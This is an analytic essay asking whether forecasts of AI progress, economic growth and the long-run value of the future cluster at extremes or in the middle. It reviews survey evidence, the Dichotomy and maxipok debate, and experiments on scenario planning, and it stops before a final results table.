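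By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the lab's AI research. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment.

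A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they came out. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counts four releases between 13 October and 18 November. Both accounts can be true, because AI can speed up parts of the work and a company can release models more often without capabilities rising faster from year to year. Still, a company has reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to play it up in an interview about its latest products. An outside assessment like the one at Anthropic would be more convincing than either.

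It is also unclear how far any acceleration extends beyond tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have focused on training their models in these areas, where a computer can verify the answer. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The next few years could therefore bring very fast progress in some fields and ordinary progress in others. Averaging the two would hide this difference, but both would occur in the same world rather than being alternative outcomes.

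### Where the LEAP panel puts its weight

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides direct evidence on whether experts expect extreme outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up to survey more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month for three years. One question describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

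According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the results, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability and the slow one 28%. That leaves about 49% for moderate progress, nearly as much as both extremes combined.

These percentages are predictions of how the panel will vote, which are not quite probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical essay, points out that the question asked what share of the panel *would choose* each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress might still answer 80% for that scenario, expecting a fifth of the panel to choose another. The institute nevertheless presented the answers as probabilities.

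The awkward wording probably inflates the moderate scenario's share, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. Suppose an expert sees an even chance of slow or rapid progress and no chance of anything in between. If, in either case, 70% of the panel would pick the right scenario, 25% would pick moderate and 5% would pick the opposite extreme, this expert should answer 25% for moderate. For the answer to be 49%, about half the panel would have to classify slow or rapid progress as moderate.

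The critical essay also objects that even the slow scenario is very ambitious. If so, people who expect a plateau have to choose "slow", which covers everything from modest progress to none at all. "Rapid" covers everything from the scenario described to an explosion. A member of the institute's team, who would not use the question to form a view about extreme possibilities, replied that it was not designed to capture them. Three shares also can't reveal the shape of a distribution. A bell curve fits them if the moderate band is about 1.3 standard deviations wide, but so do many other curves. The shares do show that the average expert did not expect the middle to be empty.

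LEAP also provides evidence about camps. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the variation in the experts' forecasts into uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts. Across all the questions, each accounts for roughly half.

By contrast, if half a panel expected growth of 2% and half expected 15%, each with a standard deviation of one point, disagreement would account for 98% of the variance. More generally, if two equal camps hold bell-curve forecasts with means a distance *d* apart, each with standard deviation σ, the variance within forecasts is σ² and the variance between them is d²/4. These are equal when d = 2σ, the largest distance at which the combined forecast still has a single peak. So if the LEAP experts formed two such camps, pooling their forecasts would produce one broad, flat-topped peak. Experts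 could be more divided on individual questions than on average, and some experts' own forecasts may have two peaks, but nothing here resembles the gap between the sceptical and concerned groups that Rosenberg and colleagues recruited because they disagreed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three futures: progress stalls, AI makes research and business far more efficient while people still set the direction, or AI builds its own successors at a pace set by the supply of computing power. According to gentic.news, Anthropic also favours the middle path, treating it as the likely one and a stall as the least likely. But in that path a firm of 100 people does the work of 10,000, which is hardly moderate by ordinary standards, so whether a forecast counts as moderate depends on the extremes its author chose.

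The LEAP answers date from 2025, before most of the evidence of acceleration, so the same experts might now give the rapid scenario more weight. In a later round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when they expected a rapid scenario to arrive. That question is easier to interpret because it doesn't require them to predict their colleagues' opinions.

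### Soon, or much later?

How fast AI improves and when it reaches a given level are separate questions, and the same evidence can affect the answers by different amounts. The METR report made Davidson much more inclined to expect full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards.

METR's own tests suggest that the first of these may not be far off. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work, and their length is the time a skilled person would need. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers are checkable. If the trend continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in the autumn of 2028, or in the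 summer of 2030 if each doubling took twice as long.

A moderate change in the trend therefore moves the date by a couple of years and leaves no gap between early and late dates. A constant doubling time also doesn't show that AI is accelerating its own development, because a loop with *r* above 1 would shorten the doubling time. The larger uncertainty is whether an AI that can complete a year-long software task could also run a research programme. If it couldn't, full automation might have to wait for advances whose timing nobody can predict, which would add a long tail of late dates.

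The researcher Ege Erdil's forecasts have this kind of shape. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Such an explosion would presumably bring full automation with it, so the chance of full automation before 2029 should also be about 20%.

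If the chance of full automation were the same every year and the median were 2040, the probability before 2029 would be only about 10%. Erdil's figure is twice that, which implies roughly ten percentage points of probability a year until the end of 2028 and fewer than three a year from then until 2040, with the remaining half after 2040. A good reason for a view like this is that companies are adding chips and money at a pace they can't sustain for decades, so if the current approach can reach full automation, it will probably do so fairly soon.

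That gives an early peak and a long tail, much like Kokotajlo's distribution. A second peak would require a reason to expect a later burst of progress, such as a new method expected around a particular date, and nobody has offered such a reason. Describing the dates as "soon or much later" therefore exaggerates the split. Erdil's own figures put around 30% of the probability between 2029 and 2040.

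### From capability to growth

Murray's figures of 2% and 15% refer to economic growth, which depends on more than what AI can do. Specialists disagree about how closely growth is linked to AI capabilities. METR (2025) staff noted, in a pilot study of faster AI progress with the Forecasting Research Institute, that some people think automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic.

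The best-known argument for doubt comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products across the economy. Adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws can change. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can be deadly.

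People often cite this argument in favour of the 2% world, but it also makes the middle more likely. Suppose AI eventually multiplies economic output by ten, on top of ordinary growth of 2% a year, and that the gain arrives at a steady rate while adoption spreads:

| Years for adoption to spread | Annual growth during that time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 8% |
| 80 | 5% |

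If adoption takes forty years, roughly as long as electricity took in factories, growth is 8% a year, which Murray said matched neither group of forecasters. Someone sure that AI will be extremely powerful but unsure how fast it will spread should give growth in that range a substantial probability. So even if capabilities end up at one of two extremes, differences in adoption speed would fill in much of the gap in growth.

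AI may well spread faster than electricity did. A company can give work to an AI system over the internet much as it would to a remote employee, without rebuilding anything, and the system can help with whatever reorganisation is needed. That would shorten the times in the table and raise the growth rates, but by different amounts in different industries. Software firms could change within a few years while hospitals and builders took decades. National growth is an average over all industries, so a middling figure would be a real outcome in this case, rather than just the result of averaging across scenarios.

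The case for two clusters in growth is stronger if AI and robots can do *every* task, including building more AI chips and robots. At present an economy can't grow very fast by adding machines, because it runs short of people to work with them. If machines needed no people, that constraint would disappear. Suppose $100 of machines produces $40 of goods a year, the owners reinvest half of that in new machines, and $5 of machines wears out. The stock of machines and its output would then both grow by 15% a year. But if people still had to do some essential tasks, those tasks would eventually hold growth back, however good the machines were at everything else. Automating the last few tasks could therefore affect growth more than automating all the earlier ones.

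This threshold is real and gives forecasters of 2% and 15% growth something definite to disagree about, but it doesn't rule out the rates in between. If the same machines produced 26 a year instead of 40, growth would be 8%, and nobody knows how productive a fully automated economy would be or how much of its output people would choose to reinvest. An economy going from 2% to 15% would also have to pass through the intermediate rates, and it could stay there for decades if the last tasks were hard to automate. A finance ministry may be right to treat normal and transformative growth as the two cases most worth planning for, but it would need a further argument to give 8% the one-in-many-millions chance it has in the two-world example.

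## Is the long-run value of the future either very high or near zero?

Many writers on existential risk doubt that the value of humanity's whole future could settle at a middling level, as economic growth could if it stayed at 8% a year for decades. They picture two clusters of futures, one in which civilisation survives and flourishes and one in which it loses nearly everything.

### Where the two clusters come from

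In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that utilitarians should care less about how soon humanity settles space than about whether it ever does, because a delay would lose only a small part of the future while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) turns this into a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

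An existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Some of these catastrophes leave survivors, for example if technology stops advancing for good or an advanced society is irreparably bad. Bostrom calculates that at least 10¹⁶ lives are at stake if Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives.

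These numbers show that the future matters a great deal, but not that preventing catastrophe is the best way to improve it. Beckstead (2013) pointed out in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that smaller changes can last too. The US Constitution could easily have been different, and it still constrains American governments. If today's values or institutions shape the far future in a similar way, improving them might do more good than reducing existential risk.

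In an email reply that Beckstead published, Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is more useful when the likely futures divide fairly sharply into "two distinct categories", one very good and the other very bad. He gave two reasons to expect this: extinction is all or nothing, and many fairly good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. But he also conceded that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the value of the future might vary with them.

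*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, a personal essay, describes a popular AI version of this picture, an "extremely simplified" story told on the forum LessWrong. In the story, a tremendously powerful AI arrives fairly soon. Something close to utopia follows if people have solved the problem of aligning it, and otherwise everyone dies. The essay instead predicts that AI will improve gradually and that people will strike bargains with each other and with AIs, which would put much of the probability between these extremes.

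### What Dichotomy says

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), measure the value of the future on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. A future near the middle of this scale could be far more pleasant than the present.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) define Dichotomy as the thesis that the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take", with one cluster of outcomes near zero and the other at some high value. The claim that nobody can move the future out of these clusters matters as much as the bimodal shape.

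If that is right, maxipok follows from two modest assumptions: that people can change the chance of catastrophe, and that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. If it is wrong, an action can help in two ways. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if someone does nothing useful and K₀ the expected value of the future if there is no catastrophe, and let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if they act. Counting catastrophe as zero, the action changes expected value by

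(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain from making the future better if civilisation survives.

MacAskill and Assadi show how maxipok can conflict with maximizing expected value. In their example, terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that they will use them to do so this century. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian rule and make the future 5% worse forever. If extinction is worth 0 and survival without the world government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. Under maxipok, we should still choose the world government, but that would maximize expected value only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

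The example depends on how the 5% loss arises. Suppose the world government instead had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent and worthless tyranny, and was otherwise harmless. The expected value would still be 0.95, but the loss would come from an existential risk. Someone applying Maxipok would compare this 5% risk with a 1% risk and correctly reject the plan. Under Dichotomy, every large loss comes from an existential risk in this way.

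### Would surviving societies converge?

MacAskill and Assadi compare Bostrom's second reason to gravity. An object that passes close enough to a planet falls into orbit or hits it, while one further away escapes. Similarly, any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might be drawn towards 90% or more.

One argument for this starts with how people spend money. Someone's own comforts bring less and less extra satisfaction as they get richer, but a person who wants to do good may value the thousandth life saved as much as the first. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

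ln(x) + y/1000,

where *x* is spending on themselves and *y* is spending on doing good. This person cares very little about doing good and spends the first 1,000 units on themselves. But beyond that point an extra unit of comfort is worth less than an extra unit of good, so all further spending goes to *y*. With a fortune of a million units, they would give away 99.9% of it. If future people are immensely rich, even weak moral motives could direct most of their resources.

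MacAskill and Assadi reply that the desires that can never be fully satisfied may not be moral ones. People could want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies for the sake of having them. If many people each want to be the richest, their combined demand has no limit either. Those who do act on moral beliefs may be mistaken and, for example, fill the universe with temples to their god. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

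Widespread moral error is harder to dismiss than the dictator, which a defender could call improbable. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with serious wrongs, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that even the victims often did not see them as wrong. Future societies may reason better, especially with AI's help. One reader of the paper suggested that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should come to agree as they share information. This agreement would make their societies similar but might not make them good.

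### Could value have a ceiling?

If the value of the future has a fairly low upper limit, most societies that survive might get close to it. MacAskill and Assadi find some intuitive support for a low limit by considering a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with no war and very little suffering. It seems to them that no future could be so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of this utopia.

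However, the ceiling has to fall within a certain range. Many societies will fall well short of it if it is too high, and if it is too low, the world may already be near it, so survival would add little.

If value has a ceiling, the value of human actions also depends on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere in the universe. Suppose the universe's value is *t*/(1 + *t*), where *t* is its total wellbeing, so value can never exceed 1. If humanity is alone and doubles its wellbeing from 9 to 18, value rises only from 0.90 to 0.95. But if alien civilisations already contribute 1,000, the same doubling almost doubles the value humanity adds. In a well-populated universe, someone who believes in a ceiling should therefore act much like someone who doesn't, because an excellent human future is again much more valuable than a mediocre one.

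Suffering is a bigger problem for the view that the future's value is either very high or near zero. A wonderful society ten times as large may plausibly be not much better, but a hell ten times as large does seem about ten times as bad. If value has an upper limit but no lower one, bad futures can be spread over a huge range below zero, and making one less bad could matter enormously. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if the common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, even a tiny chance of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems being optimised for suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Maxipok would then be badly wrong. The reader who raised the point about agreement also doubted that such hells are likely, because people who would rather die could usually end their lives, but made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat.

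### What if the best is vastly better than the rest?

Dichotomy could still be true if the best use of resources produced far more value than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that makes anything else achieves almost nothing compared with one that makes valorium. In their precise version, the other positive uses are on average less than a thousandth as good as the best.

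The argument requires that the likely arrangements of matter be nearly worthless, not just nearly all the possible ones, because people choose which arrangements to make. The evidence on this is thin. Some reports suggest that the best experiences are far better than most others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work in a similar way.

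MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a test in which readers choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. If the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than anything they have known, they should gamble. Few would, though this may only show that people cannot imagine such an experience. Evolution did not select for the greatest possible happiness, so joys far greater than any we know could exist.

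MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, which seems right, since a handful of memoirs and a survey about human feelings are weak evidence about what minds could experience in the far future. They argue that even if valorium exists, the future could still have intermediate value.

### A divided universe

Several groups with different values could share the future's resources. If a fraction *s* goes to making valorium and everything else is a thousandth as good, the value of the future is

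s + (1 − s)/1000.

If *s* is 30%, the total is about 0.3. However extreme the difference between valorium and everything else, the total can still fall anywhere from near zero to 1. People might divide their own budgets in the same way.

Such a division could last. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much stronger attacker because stars are so far apart. Whoever claimed a region first might then keep it indefinitely. Actions that increased the share held by people with better values would improve the future slightly but permanently, even if they prevented no catastrophe.

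One reader replied that dividing the universe among a vast number of groups could restore the two clusters. Suppose there are 10,000 equal groups, and each independently has a 30% chance of making valorium. The share that make it would almost always be between 29% and 31%, so futures would cluster there and at extinction. But the upper cluster is far below the best future, and people could still move it, for example to 40% if better moral education raised each group's chance to 40%. The groups are also unlikely to be independent, because they would inherit ideas from the same few civilisations on Earth, and that would spread the upper cluster out.

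### Doubt about Dichotomy

Anyone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should give middle values some probability. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to Dichotomy, which rules out values between 0.1 and 0.9, and a 50% chance to a view on which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Their overall forecast puts 40% of the probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone 90% sure of Dichotomy, with the other 10% on the same alternative, should still put 8% there.

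This reasoning could fail if the theories disagree about how much is at stake. If the best futures were a thousand times more valuable under Dichotomy than under its rivals, a planner might reasonably act as though Dichotomy were true while doubting it. MacAskill and Assadi see little reason to think that convergence or a ceiling on value would raise the stakes in this way. On the standard ways of comparing moral theories, a ceiling does not make the best futures better. For valorium, some of those methods do make the best futures far more valuable, but they also let more extreme claims dominate even as those claims become less likely, which suggests a fault in the methods. A 1% chance that valorium is a thousand times better than everything else contributes 10 to the expected value, a 0.1% chance that it is 100,000 times better contributes 100, and a 0.01% chance that it is ten billion times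 better contributes a million.

The distribution of possible futures by value could have a single peak near zero and a thin tail of better futures, rather than two clusters or an even spread. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a model with this shape, in which value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and fewer than one in a thousand are worth more than 0.5. Raising any one factor by a fifth raises the future's value by a fifth, so partial improvements matter.

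The model assumes that nobody deliberately aims for the best future. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out, very few ways of shaping metal produce something that can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

### A weaker Dichotomy

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objected that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked an unusually strong version of maxipok, which needed an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy to support it. Bostrom had called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can't be true or false, so we should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow. One failure, such as the world government case, is not enough to make that comparison.

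Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker claim more plausible, that most lock-ins that predictably take the world away from the best outcomes leave it with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. A "lock-in" here means that some value, institution or distribution of power becomes practically permanent. Lock-ins that severe would themselves be existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already count them. Cotton-Barratt accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a good civilisation and a useless one.

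Whether "most" is right depends on how much a typical lock-in fixes. In the model with five factors, suppose a lock-in freezes some of them at random levels, and that people would otherwise have perfected those factors:

| Factors frozen | Chance of losing more than 90% of value | Chance of losing more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 85% |
| 3 | 60% | 97% |
| 5 | 92% | Over 99% |

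The weaker claim holds if nearly everything is frozen, as it might be under a permanent global regime, but it usually fails if only one factor is frozen, as might happen with a treaty on the legal rights of digital minds. The two columns also differ a great deal, so the answer depends on how large a loss counts as "drastic". Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers have not agreed on exactly what an existential catastrophe is.

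Maxipok also has a practical advantage. Another reader observed that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

### Improving a middling future

Partial improvements matter in the long run only if they last. MacAskill and Assadi argue that advanced AI could make them last, because an AI told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups and check that its goals had not drifted. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. A sceptic could still hold that the effects of everything short of extinction, including dictatorships and world wars, eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi respond that this view would not support maxipok anyway, because it would favour only the survival of some civilisation descended from ours, which could be a civilisation of AIs that had replaced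 humanity.

If some improvements do last, they could be very valuable. MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if it does. Removing all the risk would raise expected value from 0.08 to 0.10. Raising the value of a future without catastrophe from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good. The example does not show which is easier, and MacAskill considers the difficulty of improving the long-run future the strongest argument against giving it priority.

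A low score on this scale can also be misleading. In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse pointed out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be vastly better than today's world, and that its joy and freedom would be real. When someone asked whether it would be wiser to aim for such a future than to gamble on a nearly perfect one, Moorhouse hoped that similar actions would serve both aims, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

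People who believe in Dichotomy and people who don't won't always agree about a plan. For example, giving one wise-seeming leader total control might raise the chance of a superb future while making most other futures worse. Someone who believes in Dichotomy would consider only whether the plan makes the upper cluster more likely, while someone who doesn't would also have to count its effect on all the futures in between, even if no single one of them is likely.

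## Does scenario planning improve judgement?

People who can't agree on how likely the middling futures are can still prepare for several different futures. Scenario planning is one way to do this, and its advocates think it also improves people's judgement about the future. Companies and governments have used it for half a century, but researchers have seldom tested it. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports a search for experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, which found three, all with students.

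### What planners claim, and why many avoid probabilities

Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, liken the method to a flight simulator. Managers who have rehearsed several futures should notice sooner when one of them begins to unfold, and they may question long-held assumptions. Schoemaker, who has founded a scenario planning company, also argued in an earlier article for MIT Sloan Management Review that the method helps managers imagine a wider range of futures.

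Many planners refuse to say how likely each scenario is. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) explains that probabilities make sense only if someone can list everything that might happen. A government thinking about the next twenty years can't do that the way a card player can. Planners also worry that people will dismiss a disaster if it is given a low probability, even when that probability is based on very little knowledge.

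A forecaster can partly answer the first point by reserving some probability for "something else". The probabilities of the named scenarios then don't have to add up to 100%, though this doesn't reveal what else might happen. The second point is a good reason to say how much evidence supports a number, but a planner who gives no number still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for the disaster.

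Planners usually ask for "plausible" futures rather than "probable" ones, hoping the word will stretch people's thinking further. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. Their participants gave extreme high and low values for outcomes related to either the coronavirus pandemic or the British housing market. One group had to choose extreme values that were still probable, another had to choose extreme values that were still plausible, and a third had to choose surprising values. The "probable" and "plausible" groups gave similar answers, and the "surprising" group gave more extreme ones.

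People consider a wider range of futures when they are asked for surprising outcomes, but not when the question merely avoids the word "probable". A finance ministry could therefore ask its advisers for a surprisingly high growth rate as well as a plausible one. Their answers would be more extreme, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

A confidence range is one that a forecaster is, say, 90% sure will contain the true value. People usually make these ranges too narrow. In experiments published in 1993, Schoemaker had MBA students choose a strategic issue they knew about and give ranges for related quantities, such as a profit margin or market share. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

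According to Phadnis and colleagues, the study had no control group, so it doesn't establish that scenarios reduce overconfidence. Some of the students might have widened their ranges simply because they thought about the question twice. A controlled experiment published in 1996 found the opposite effect. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate up to five decades ahead, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than those who hadn't. The forecasts extend into the 2040s, so we can't yet tell whether that confidence was justified.

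Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one bias against another. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer event that includes it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. For example, "AI automates research and growth passes 10%" may sound more likely than "growth passes 10%", although it can't be. If a vivid story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely, it could offset the habit of ignoring extremes. But scenarios could also backfire. Schoemaker mentions in MIT Sloan Management Review that when people have to give reasons for extreme outcomes, their ranges sometimes shrink because they don't believe their own reasons.

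Researchers still dispute this explanation. Derbyshire and colleagues wrote that neither Phadnis's team nor their own had replicated Schoemaker's finding, and Schoemaker objected that they had misdescribed the evidence. In a reply, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) conceded that the 1993 paper had not directly tested the conjunction fallacy, but complained that it had left out details that other researchers needed. Schoemaker's objection has some merit, because Phadnis's team measured how sure people were of their advice, not how wide their ranges were. Someone can become much less sure about future trade and still be certain that a port needs a new road.

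Scenarios may help with a different bias, framing bias, in which people choose differently depending on how the options are described. For example, they might approve a project with an 80% chance of success but reject one with a 20% chance of failure. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of one, or a control group. They found that scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just put effort into a method may well think it helped.

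### When scenarios made forecasts worse

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) showed 68 business students graphs of past demand for six phones and tablets. Demand for each product varied randomly around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125, and the researchers could check the students' forecasts against it. Some students saw only the graphs. Others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong language.

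| | Average error of the forecasts, in units |
|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 |

The students with scenarios seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest movement in the graph and discounted the other, rather than settling on the middle, which was right in this case. When the last figure was 10 units above a product's average, a typical student without scenarios forecast about 11 units too high, and a typical student with scenarios about 15.

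Scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. The standard deviation of demand was 12.5 units for some products and 25 for the others, but in every group the students' stated confidence implied a standard deviation of only about 5 or 6. The students still rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5 on average, so participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that a scenario exercise has worked.

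This was a hard test for the method because the scenarios contained no real information about demand. In a real company, news of a dispute with a supplier should change the forecast. The students also received their scenarios ready-made. People who write their own may take both scenarios more seriously, but they won't necessarily be less biased. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. Giving participants real but one-sided views of the business environment beforehand dramatically changed how they saw the future and the scenarios they developed.

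### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues ran their own studies with people who plan American freight transport. Three agencies invited experts to help them choose investments for the next 30 years. The experts first said which investments they supported and how sure they were. Each then spent a morning working with one of three or four scenarios, assigned at random within each type of organisation, and answered again. In the afternoon they saw how the investments had fared in all the scenarios, and answered a third time.

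At a state transport department, 55% of the answers changed between the first and last questionnaires, and the share supporting the investments fell from 80% to 73%. At an ocean port, 69% of the answers changed. But average confidence barely changed, and at the port it was 81% both before and after.

Experts at the port tended to change their minds in line with their group's scenario. After the morning session, 47% of all changes were in the investment's favour, but the figure was 63% for investments the group considered useful in its scenario and 31% for those it considered wasteful. Experts who had been completely certain at the start changed only about 37% of their answers.

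The random assignment makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but not conclusive. The group's own votes determined which investments counted as useful, and the experts had just discussed the investments together, so their colleagues may have influenced them more than the scenario did. If the scenario did cause the changes, that isn't entirely good, because each expert moved towards a randomly assigned future and nobody had said how likely it was.

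In the third study, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between committing to specific projects and keeping their options open to varying degrees. After the experts had seen all the scenarios, the share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, while the share favouring a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. Schoemaker and Phadnis later wrote that the scenarios had led the experts towards flexible approaches. This is true of some of the experts, but half the answers still favoured the least flexible option.

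Flexibility is valuable if a planner will learn which future is coming in time to adapt, and if the benefit of that information outweighs the harm from delay. The study didn't measure either condition. None of the three had a comparison group that answered the questions again without using scenarios, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. Some of the changes would probably have happened without the scenarios.

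### How detailed stories inflate probabilities

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports on a project that collected experts' predictions for almost twenty years. The experts usually rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as low, middling or high economic growth, from 0 to 10. Since exactly one of the three had to happen, the ratings should have added up to 10.

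Tetlock also had experts imagine possible futures in detail before judging how likely they were. As they worked through more and more stories, each one came to seem more likely, and the total could rise above 100%. Suppose an adviser starts by giving the transformative world a 30% chance and the normal world 70%. The adviser then reads three stories about how AI might transform the economy and two about how it might not, and judges each story separately:

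| Story | Chance given to it |
|---|---|
| AI automates research | 20% |
| Cheap robots take over factories | 20% |
| AI firms replace ordinary ones | 20% |
| AI progress stalls | 35% |
| AI improves, but businesses adopt it slowly | 30% |
| **Total** | **125%** |

If these stories cover every possibility and don't overlap, their probabilities can't add up to 125%. Dividing each one by 1.25 brings the total back to 100%, but the transformative world now has a 48% chance instead of the original 30%, partly because someone wrote three stories about it and only two about the normal world. A story about 8% growth would have raised the probability of a middle outcome in the same way.

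The adviser might have been right to raise the 30%, since stories can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, as planners intend. But raising the probability of one world must lower the probability of the other, and people who judge the stories one at a time easily forget to make that second adjustment.

Tetlock found that the problem was worse among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and see several sides of a question. They could easily imagine how each future might come about, so they gave too much weight to too many of them. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, as LeCompte notes in a review of the book. Scenario planning may therefore help least with experts who are already open-minded.

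### Scenario training against probability training

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that one competing team, the Good Judgment Project, ran during the tournament. In the first year, starting in September 2011, the project randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Both courses took about 45 minutes.

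Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change or let probabilities add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. For a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2. The project also varied whether people worked alone, worked alone but saw the crowd's forecasts, or worked in teams. These are the average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

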